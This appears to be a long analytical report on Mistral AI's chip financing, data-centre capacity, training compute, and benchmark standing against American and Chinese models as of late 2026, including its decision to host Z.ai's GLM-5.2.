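Suppose Mistral borrows €1 billion to buy chips, at 8% interest over five years. The rate is slightly below the 9% on the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, and the term matches an ECU. If Mistral makes the same payment every year, the formula is:

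annual payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

For this loan the result is €250 million a year. Mistral would pay about €1.25 billion in total, of which €250 million is interest. Other rates and terms give these annual payments:

| Interest rate | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | €374 million | €237 million | €179 million |
| 8% | €388 million | €250 million | €192 million |
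| 10% | €402 million | €264 million | €205 million |

The length of the loan affects the annual payments much more than the interest rate does. At 8%, cutting the loan from five years to three adds €138 million a year, while raising the rate from 8% to 10% on a five-year loan adds only about €13 million a year. A bank is unlikely to lend for longer than Mistral's customer contracts last, so Mistral has a strong reason to ask customers for five-year contracts.

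Customers also have to cover rent and electricity, which the earlier estimates for Borlänge suggest would cost roughly €65 million a year at a site of about this size. Mistral would then need €315 million a year from customers to break even.

A bank would want more than that, in case a customer fails or costs rise. If it required income after running costs to be 1.3 times the loan payment, Mistral would need €391 million a year, made up of €326 million to meet that requirement and €65 million for running costs. Over five years its customers would have to commit about €1.95 billion, nearly twice the loan. Microsoft's agreement would nearly support such a loan by itself, even if it is worth only $2 billion over five years.

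Five equal customers would each have to commit €78 million a year. If one stopped paying and Mistral could not replace it, the remaining income would fall about €3 million short of covering the loan and running costs. The bank's margin would therefore almost cover the loss of one customer.

A delay is as dangerous as losing a customer. If the site opens a year late, unpaid interest raises the debt to €1.08 billion. If the customers' five years began when they signed, only four years of payments remain, and the annual loan payment rises to €326 million, which uses up the entire margin even if no customer fails. If the five years begin when the site opens, the payment rises only to €270 million, so the start date in an ECU contract matters a great deal to both Mistral and its bank.

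Mensch's estimates imply that a site brings in about twice what it costs over five years. The chips and running costs in this example come to about €1.3 billion over that period, before interest. At Mensch's ratio the site would bring in €530 million a year, so as a rough estimate, advance commitments would have to cover three quarters of its sales. Mistral could sell the remaining capacity at short notice or use it for its own models.

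The equipment for a one-gigawatt site costs $32 billion, or about €28 billion, according to Foxconn's figures. If Mistral financed all of it in the same way, customers would have to commit about €11 billion a year, 11 times the annual sales Mistral hopes to reach by the end of 2026.

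## How much computing power will Mistral have, and what could it train?

Mistral wants 200 MW of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. In late 2026, its main working site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, has 44 MW. If Mistral used all 13,800 of the newest chips there for a single three-month training run, the run would be about a fifth the size of the largest known run. In practice, it can spare the chips for only part of that time because researchers and customers also need them.

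### Mistral's sites

| Site | Power | Chips | Main purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | 13,800 Nvidia GB300s, plus older GB200s | Training | Running |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Inference | Due to open in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Digital Realty's Paris South campus | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Serving customers | Announced in June 2026; possibly the same site as Les Ulis |
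| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Training and running new models | Under construction, due in 2027 |

Sources give different opening dates for Bruyères because it opened in stages. According to Mistral AI's timeline, racks of GB200 chips arrived in July 2025 and the first GB300s in December. The GB200s were serving users by February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the site has been training models since early 2026. Linklaters' later date of the second quarter of 2026 applies to the 13,800 GB300s that Mistral borrowed money to buy. The site opened in early 2026, but most of its computing power probably came a few months later.

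The number of chips is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* put it at 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, a family that includes both the GB200 and the GB300. In June 2026 Nvidia said 18,000 GB200 systems were already operational. Mistral can't have both 18,000 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s at Bruyères, because together they would need far more than 44 MW.

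The figure of 18,000 chips is probably the total for GB300s and GB200s together. Based on power figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts and a GB200 about 2.1, including each chip's share of the servers and network. At those rates, 13,800 GB300s would use 31 MW, and adding 4,200 GB200s would bring the total to 39 MW, close to the 40 MW that VentureBeat gives for the site. Laurent notes that Mistral has not said how much of the 44 MW the GB300s use.

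w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) and VentureBeat both expected Les Ulis to open in the third quarter of 2026. Techzine put it in 2027, but its article draws on VentureBeat's, so the later date is probably a mistake.

Les Ulis and the Digital Realty site may be the same place, so Mistral's total could be 77 MW or 87 MW. Mistral announced Les Ulis in late May. Two weeks later, Režić (2026) reported in *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty* that the data centre company Digital Realty would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster on its campus south of Paris. Both sites have the same capacity and serve customers, but neither VentureBeat nor Režić connects them.

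### How much of the 200 MW exists?

Bruyères provides 22% of the 200 MW target, or 27% with Les Ulis. Borlänge and the possible second Paris site would raise the share to between 39% and 44%. Mistral has not said where it will find the other 113 to 123 MW, and it has only about a year left to reach the target.

A new building takes longer than that. The third one at Borlänge, for example, should not be complete until early 2028. Mistral will therefore have to rent space that is already built or nearly finished. The target may also be easier to meet than it sounds. Linklaters describes an ambition to "secure" 200 MW by the end of 2027, and Mistral could do that by signing leases for sites that open later.

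The money announced so far may not be enough for 200 MW either. VentureBeat puts Mistral's budget for data centres in France and Sweden at €4 billion ($4.66 billion). At $32 million to $47 million per megawatt, that would pay for 99 to 146 MW of complete sites, including chips. It would buy more capacity if landlords paid for the buildings, as EcoDataCenter is doing at Borlänge.

The 1 GW target for 2030 is much less certain. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that almost none of that capacity existed. Bruyères makes up only 4% of the target. One possible location for the rest is Campus AI, a planned 1.4 GW site in France that Mistral is helping to develop with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the investment company MGX. It could hold the whole gigawatt, but the partners have not said how much of the site's capacity Mistral would use.

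### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run depends on four things:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI rates the GB200 at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, or about 5×10¹⁵ operations per second. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but halve the speed to about 2.5×10¹⁵. Epoch AI treats the GB300 as equivalent to the GB200 in its estimates, so it is reasonable to assume the same speed for Mistral's newer chips.

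Chips never reach their peak for long, because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Suppose Mistral's chips achieve 35% of it and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

13,800 × 2.5×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 9.4×10²⁵ FLOP

The 35% figure is optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Mistral's newer chips may do better, but only if the whole cluster works well. Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, told a conference in May that staff had been "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get the best speed out of Bruyères.

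| Assumption changed | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (13,800 chips, 16-bit, 35% of peak, 90 days) | 9.4×10²⁵ |
| 15% of peak | 4.0×10²⁵ |
| Half the chips | 4.7×10²⁵ |
| Half the chips at 15% of peak | 2.0×10²⁵ |
| 18,000 chips | 1.2×10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.4×10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 1.9×10²⁶ |
| 18,000 chips, 8-bit numbers and 180 days | 3.8×10²⁶ |

The 8-bit row assumes that training is about 1.5 times as fast as in 16-bit, based on the speeds Denain and Wu use, although the chip's peak speed doubles. Doubling the length of the run has a larger effect. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times. But a developer that trains for six months has to wait longer to sell the model, and competitors may have improved on its methods by the time it finishes.

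These figures also assume ordinary training on a fixed body of data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from those it gets right. Generating the attempts takes much of the time and uses the chips inefficiently, so Denain and Wu assume at most 20% of the chips' peak speed. If Mistral achieved 10%, 90 days of reinforcement learning on all 13,800 chips would use only 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

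### How large are the leading training runs?

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Mistral's 13,800 chips would need 16 months to match that at 35% of their peak speed. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical recent leading model took about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to what Mistral could do in three months.

So Bruyères is big enough to train a model on the scale of some leading ones, provided that Mistral uses it for little else. But this comparison may make Mistral look closer to the leaders than it is, because developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, and some runs may have exceeded Grok 4's without Epoch AI knowing.

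Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a company whose chips could supply a fifth of the largest run's compute could supply only a twenty-fifth a year later if it added none.

New sites would help Mistral keep up. With 200 MW, it could run about 90,000 GB300s, enough for a 90-day training run of 6×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly larger than Grok 4's. Borlänge alone would add the equivalent of about 10,000 GB300s, or more if its Vera Rubin chips do more work per watt. But growing from 44 MW to 200 MW is about a 4.5-fold increase in a year and a half, well short of the elevenfold increase Epoch AI's trend implies for the same period. Better chips would make up some of the difference.

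### How much capacity do OpenAI and Anthropic have?

The most recent detailed estimates are for the end of 2025. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI, in an investor memo, put its own capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. Those figures are 43 and 32 times the capacity of Bruyères, which Mistral did not finish equipping until 2026.

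Chips differ in how much work they do per watt, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts each developer's capacity into an equivalent number of H100s. By the same method, Mistral's 13,800 GB300s equal about 35,000 H100s.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of Mistral's 13,800 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 45 |
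| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 34 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 29 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 18 |

At that size, OpenAI could have used a tenth of its chips for 90 days, at 35% of peak performance, to complete a training run almost as large as Grok 4's. It could have done several such runs at once, while Mistral would need all its computing power for one much smaller run. Epoch AI says a developer with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023; in proportion, Mistral could do one or two.

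The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable than the one for OpenAI because it comes from a competitor that was telling investors about its own lead. Anthropic also spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with having about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch's range for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and the low end is 24 times what Mistral has.

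Evidence from individual sites supports a high figure for Anthropic. Amazon built a campus for it in Indiana as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the computers there could draw more than 600 MW in late 2025, about 14 times the capacity of Bruyères. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Amazon Trainium2 chips and expected to have nearly 1 GW of Amazon's chips by the end of the year.

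OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown since then, but neither has published a capacity figure for late 2026. In its memo, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI's own target was more than 10 GW within a year and 30 GW by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

If all three companies met these figures, Anthropic would have 35 to 40 times Mistral's capacity at the end of 2027, and OpenAI would have 30 times as much as Mistral in 2030. Mistral would have kept the ratio from getting worse, but the gap in gigawatts would be many times larger. Mistral's 200 MW in 2027 would match OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, though newer chips would provide more than twice as much computing with the same power.

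### Why a final training run gets only some of the chips

A 90-day run on every chip is close to the most computing power a developer could use to train one model, because the developer also needs chips for experiments, generating artificial training data and training models it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of their research and development (R&D) compute budgets three companies spent on final training runs. For OpenAI, they used reported spending from 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they took total R&D compute spending from stock market filings and calculated the cost of training each released model from its estimated training compute in FLOP.

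| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies are a better comparison for Mistral than OpenAI is because their budgets are much smaller than OpenAI's. A company that follows the leaders can skip some experiments by learning from their published work or training on the output of their models. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not. MiniMax's share is uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost, and without its video models the share falls to about 12%.

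Serving customers takes another large part of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas in 2024 more of it went to R&D. Anthropic used a smaller share to serve customers, less than a third in early 2026.

Mistral has not published how it divides its computing power. If it used half of its 13,800 GB300s for R&D, and between 9.6% and 22.6% of that half for final training runs, those runs would get the equivalent of 18 to 41 days a year on all the chips. At 35% of peak speed, that would be 1.8×10²⁵ to 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP, or 4–9% of the computation used to train Grok 4. This total would have to cover every model Mistral released that year.

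Mistral may be able to devote more than half of its computing power to R&D. In August 2026 it said that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, so much of the inference uses other companies' chips. Les Ulis should take over some of the remaining inference. But even if Bruyères served no customers and Mistral matched MiniMax by giving 22.6% of its R&D computing power to final training runs, those runs would get the equivalent of only 82 days a year of the site's full capacity.

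Training fewer models would leave more computing power for each one. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in May that the company had stopped offering separate models for images, reasoning and coding because its main model, Medium 3.5, now does all three. Lample also said that AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, generate far more text than earlier products, which increases the computing power needed for inference.

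Mistral plans to sell computing power, so the 200 MW figure is a poor guide to how much it will have for training. Microsoft and the buyers of European Compute Units will use part of the new capacity. Mistral also lets customers run other developers' models on its machines, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Lacroix said in May that Mistral was building data centres to secure capacity "not only for ourselves but also for our customers".

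### Renting more chips

Mistral could rent some of the chips it trains on. Renting would suit a final training run, which needs a great many chips for a few months.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 73,000 GB300s for 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 35% of peak. Mistral has 13,800 at Bruyères, so it would need roughly 60,000 more. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic pays SpaceX $3,800 a month per chip. At that price, renting the extra chips for three months would cost about $680 million, roughly a fifth of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026. Renting enough chips to double the Bruyères total for one 90-day run would cost about $160 million.

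Suppliers may refuse to rent so many chips for only three months. Reflection AI, a young American developer, agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s until 2029. At Anthropic's price, that would rent about 39,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Mistral has bought for Bruyères. The deal comes to $1.8 billion a year, more than four times Mistral's run rate in February. When suppliers do offer short contracts, they tend to charge more, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

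There is plenty of capacity outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Their share is likely to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. In May, Lacroix described compute as increasingly "supply constrained".

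A single training run works best on chips in one place with very fast connections, so 60,000 rented chips in the United States would not combine easily with the 13,800 at Bruyères, near Paris. Mistral would probably do the whole run on rented chips and keep Bruyères for experiments and customers. It would then have to rent all 73,000 chips, for about $840 million.

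## How far are Mistral's models from the leading ones, and can efficiency close the distance?

As of December 2026, Mistral's strongest model is Mistral Large 4, which came out in October. It is probably seven to ten months behind the best American models on sale, and it trails the leading Chinese open-weight models on most independent tests. Mistral trained it on about 3,800 chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic each had computing power equivalent to more than a million older chips at the end of 2025.

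### What Large 4 is and how Mistral trained it

Until October, Mistral's main model was Medium 3.5. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to developers on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through four of them, plus one that all tokens share. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of parameters in use, so a very large model can be fairly cheap to train and run. But it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, which is more than an ordinary office computer has.

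Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, used 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, according to Briski's *NVIDIA Partners With Mistral AI to Accelerate New Family of Open Models*. Large 4 therefore has about 56% more parameters in total but needs only about 20% more arithmetic per token.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training Large 4 took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. Mistral's more exact figure is 3,800. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) quoted Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, describing a 10 MW cluster in France as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The figures are consistent, since 3,800 of these chips would draw about 8 MW with their share of the servers and network.

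At 35% of peak speed, 3,800 chips perform about 1.7×10²⁵ operations in 60 days. That is about a sixth of Ostrovsky's estimate for a typical recent leading model and less than a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At 15% of peak, the total would be 0.7×10²⁵. The extra reinforcement learning would add to either figure.

### Scores on general tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the version it released on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In one coding test, FrontierCode, graders judge whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Other tests cover research-level physics, very hard exam questions,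 and how often a model invents facts.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Since 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 |
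| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |

Large 4's score comes from Maier, who cites a slightly later revision of the index and ranks the model tenth of the 23 in that comparison. The preview had also trailed open Chinese models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on the previous version of the index, where it scored 38 (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The new index uses harder tests, so the fall from 38 to 26 doesn't mean that the model got worse.

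Amazon (2026) published a comparison that includes Large 4 when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has an interest in Ergo's success, but it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI over Mistral.

| Model | DeepSWE (software engineering) | AutomationBench-AA (business tasks) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Amazon's private software test |
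|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (previous generation) | 60.1 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 40.8 |

The gap between Large 4 and the leading models varies widely between tests. Large 4's score is 83% of Opus 5.5's on DeepSWE, 46% on Amazon's private test and only 5% on the scientific tasks.

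Public tests probably make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train models on a public test's questions, even by accident, because the questions and answers spread across the internet and into training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but is well behind it on Amazon's private tasks. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. But it added harder scientific tasks at the same time, and the leaders are especially strong at those, so the private tests may explain only part of the wider gap.

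### The lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's delay by finding the day when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind, or about six months.

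Raschka gives no figure for Large 4, but it scored below Ergo on all four tests in the table, so it is probably more than six months behind the leaders. In the 177 days after a Claude model reached Ergo's level, the best closed score rose by at most 45 points, or about a quarter of a point a day. If we assume Large 4 is 10 to 30 points below Ergo, that pace adds one to four months, for a total lag of seven to ten months. The lag is longer if the leaders were improving more slowly before June.

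The comparison with the older Opus 4.8 supports an estimate of this size, because Large 4 nearly matches it on both software tests. Large 4 is well ahead of Opus 4.8 on business tasks, so the lag there must be shorter, and behind it on science, so the lag there must be longer.

By the same method, Large 4 is roughly four to seven months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, Maier described Large 4 as the best open-weight model from outside China, but Ergo overtook it within five weeks of its release.

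### Coding, cybersecurity and specialised models

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. On FrontierCode, it reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a difference too small to matter. Artificial Analysis separately measured 28% for an October version of the DeepSeek model. The two runs used different versions or settings, so whether Mistral leads depends on which measurement is used.

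Mistral's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, was just as narrow, at 41% to GLM-5.3's 40%. It lasted six days, until 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67%. That is also higher than the 60.9% Nolan gives for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so an open model can beat a leading closed one on a particular test.

Large 4 scored 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, about level with GLM-5.3, and Mistral reports that it used 47% fewer tokens per task. It is unclear whether the model improved overall between its preview and its release. Mistral reported a score of 49.8% for the preview on the same index, which is the plain average of its scores on three tests. The rise in its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41% would alone have lifted that average to 54%, so either the other two scores fell or Artificial Analysis measured the two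 versions differently.

Human graders liked Large 4's code better than you would expect from these figures. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, they preferred its answer to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22%.

Stock also called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese models ahead of it. Large 4 scored 51% on the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to measure how well agents find and fix security flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56%.

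On one part of that index, which tests whether a model can reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The result is useful to a security team that needs this work done, but it doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than the models that refused. Maier makes the same objection.

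Mistral reports that its model beat GPT-6 Astra by 42% to 41% in visual grounding, which means locating things in an image. A one-point difference can easily be due to chance.

Mistral also sells specialised models. In September its latest releases included OCR 4, which reads documents, Voxtral TTS, which turns text into speech, and Small 4. Alongside Large 3 it released nine small models that can run on laptops and robots. General rankings are a poor guide to these products. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis's published methodology, excludes its tests of image understanding and non-English languages from the main index.

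A shortage of chips should also hurt Mistral less in the market for small models. A model small enough to run on a laptop takes relatively little compute to train, so a competitor with 30 times as many chips gains less from them. But that competitor can use its largest model to help train a small one.

### The argument that compute decides

If compute determines who leads, Mistral will struggle to catch up, because the leaders' advantage compounds. More compute produces better models. Those models speed up research and bring in customers, whose money buys more compute.

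Large 4's Terminal-Bench score rose by 13 percentage points in three weeks of reinforcement learning, which is evidence that more training raises capability. Mistral reported "no signs of saturation", although that is the company's own forecast. Compute also helps after training, because a model can use more of it on each problem. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 26 for Large 4, and costs $0.98 per task. At its highest setting, it scores 58 and costs $10.04.

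The ranking of companies fits the argument less well. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in October, and both are among the three developers with the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates. But Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and its best model scored eight points lower. A company seems to need a lot of compute to lead, but having more than a rival does not guarantee a better model.

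Leading models can already do some research work. GPT-6 Astra completed 67.9% of the scientific tasks in Amazon's run, compared with 3.1% for Large 4. Mistral's researchers can rent their competitors' models, so the leaders' private advantage comes mainly from models they have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with unreleased models. These tests do not measure how much faster a laboratory becomes by using the models.

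The link from sales to compute is easier to document, since Anthropic's sales and compute commitments both grew several-fold in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's rapid growth to coding and other agentic tasks, where its models score well.

They also describe how the loop could break. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of those tasks at a fraction of the price. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume OpenAI handled for software developers at the end of March. If customers decide a cheaper model is good enough, the leaders will earn less from each advance and have less to spend on the next one.

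### The argument for efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, by improving model design, cleaning training data and using chips more efficiently. Companies behind the leaders can adopt these methods once they are public. Mistral's Large 4 is an example, because Franzen describes its design as part of a wider trend among large open models.

The lag gives a rough idea of how fast these savings accumulate. If a follower matches a leader's older model with less compute, the yearly gain in efficiency is:

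yearly gain = (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)^(12 ÷ lag in months)

If Large 4, trained with 1.7×10²⁵ operations, matches a leading model that took 10²⁶ and came out seven to ten months earlier, the compute needed for that level of performance would be falling by a factor of 8 to 20 a year. If the older model took only 5×10²⁵ operations, the factor would be about 4 to 6. The leading developers don't publish their training compute, so even this wide range is uncertain.

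Better methods explain only part of the gain. Trailing developers can also train on stronger models' output or concentrate on the skills that popular tests measure, and either would make them look more efficient than they are.

Chinese developers are the best evidence that a company can come close to the leading models with modest spending. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai's yearly budget for research compute was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores six points higher than Mistral's Large 4 on the Intelligence Index. Z.ai may have spent much more by the time it trained GLM-5.3, but the comparison is encouraging for a developer of Mistral's size.

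If Z.ai can build a stronger model than Mistral's on such a budget, a shortage of compute doesn't fully explain why Mistral is behind.

Large 4's record on running efficiency is mixed. It needs far fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 for coding, and its released version used 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench than the preview. But when Artificial Analysis tested the preview, each task cost over four times as much as with comparable open models, according to Nolan. At the same price per token, a 30% saving would still leave the cost about three times as high.

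Better hardware also makes models cheaper to run. Briski, writing for Nvidia, reports that Large 3 ran ten times as fast on a GB200 system as on the previous generation of chips. This gives Mistral no lasting advantage, since its competitors can buy the same chips and usually buy many more.

### Leaders use the same efficiencies

A more efficient training method also helps companies with more chips. If a new technique lets everyone train the same model with a fifth of the compute, Mistral can train a much better model than before, but so can Anthropic. OpenAI is already making top models more efficient. Its GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task.

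The history of open models suggests that efficiency helps followers stay close to the leaders but not catch them. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend line for one index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka published measurements showing that the best open model was 93 days behind.

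The strongest open models' lag at release has gone up and down without a clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. For more than two years, the strongest open models stayed roughly two to six months behind, even as the developers making them changed.

Mistral can hold its position only if its training runs keep growing along with the leaders'. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold each year, and the leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the effective compute of the leaders' runs would grow 50-fold a year. With the same methods and fivefold growth in its own runs, Mistral would keep a nine-month lag at nine months. If its runs only doubled, after a year they would be 2.5 times smaller than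 they needed to be to keep pace. The leaders would make a gain of that size in about three months, so Mistral's lag would grow to about 12 months.

Mistral could make one such increase with the chips it already has. A three-month run on all 13,800 of its newest chips would use about five times as much compute as Large 4 did. Mistral would need new sites such as Borlänge to repeat the increase a year later. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow and that the company was expanding its training capacity.

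### Hosting GLM-5.2

On 11 August 2026, eight weeks before the preview of Large 4, Mistral (2026) announced that its platform would run other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It argued that customers now combine several models because different tasks need different ones. Mistral would run them all on the same infrastructure, with the same service commitments and choice of region. A European company could therefore use a Chinese model without sending its data to China.

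The decision added to the criticism that Mistral is turning from an AI laboratory into a cloud provider, which earns money from whatever its customers run. FW.MEDIA headlined its September article on the funding round "MISTRAL change de métier" ("Mistral changes its line of business"). Some of Mistral's supporters describe it in similar terms. In the August announcement, Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts praised it as "a European neocloud", meaning a newer company that rents out AI computing.

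Hosting a competitor's model also conflicts with Mistral's sales pitch. In October Stock questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models. He told Nolan that China might restrict their export and that someone could alter a model to leak a customer's secrets. Mistral's hosting largely removes the export risk, because weights it has already downloaded are hard to take back. A model with altered weights could still leak secrets, although Mistral can limit what the model connects to.

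Mistral responded with its September funding, saying the €3 billion round "will significantly expand Mistral's frontier research", which it called the foundation of its infrastructure and products, and promising more compute for training. Large 4 gives that statement some support. Mistral trained the model from scratch, and graders in its own blind test gave the preview 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. By that measure, Mistral had a better model than GLM-5.2 within two months of agreeing to host it. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300.

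The two businesses also support each other. Large 4's licence lets anyone download and use the model, but a company that wants to sell access to it needs a separate agreement with Mistral, according to Maier. That protects Mistral's income from hosting, which helps pay for chips that Mistral can train on.

However, they compete for those chips. Training the flagship model, Large 4, has so far taken only 3,800 GPUs for two months, about a fifth of the roughly 18,000 that Mistral appears to have at Bruyères. Renting the same capacity would cost about $29 million at FutureSearch's estimate of SpaceX's price, or less than 1% of the September round. Experiments and salaries cost much more, but Mistral could afford a final training run several times larger. Its choice between such a run and leaving the chips to paying customers will be better evidence of its direction than its decision to host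 GLM-5.2.

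## Why do customers buy from Mistral when stronger models are on sale?

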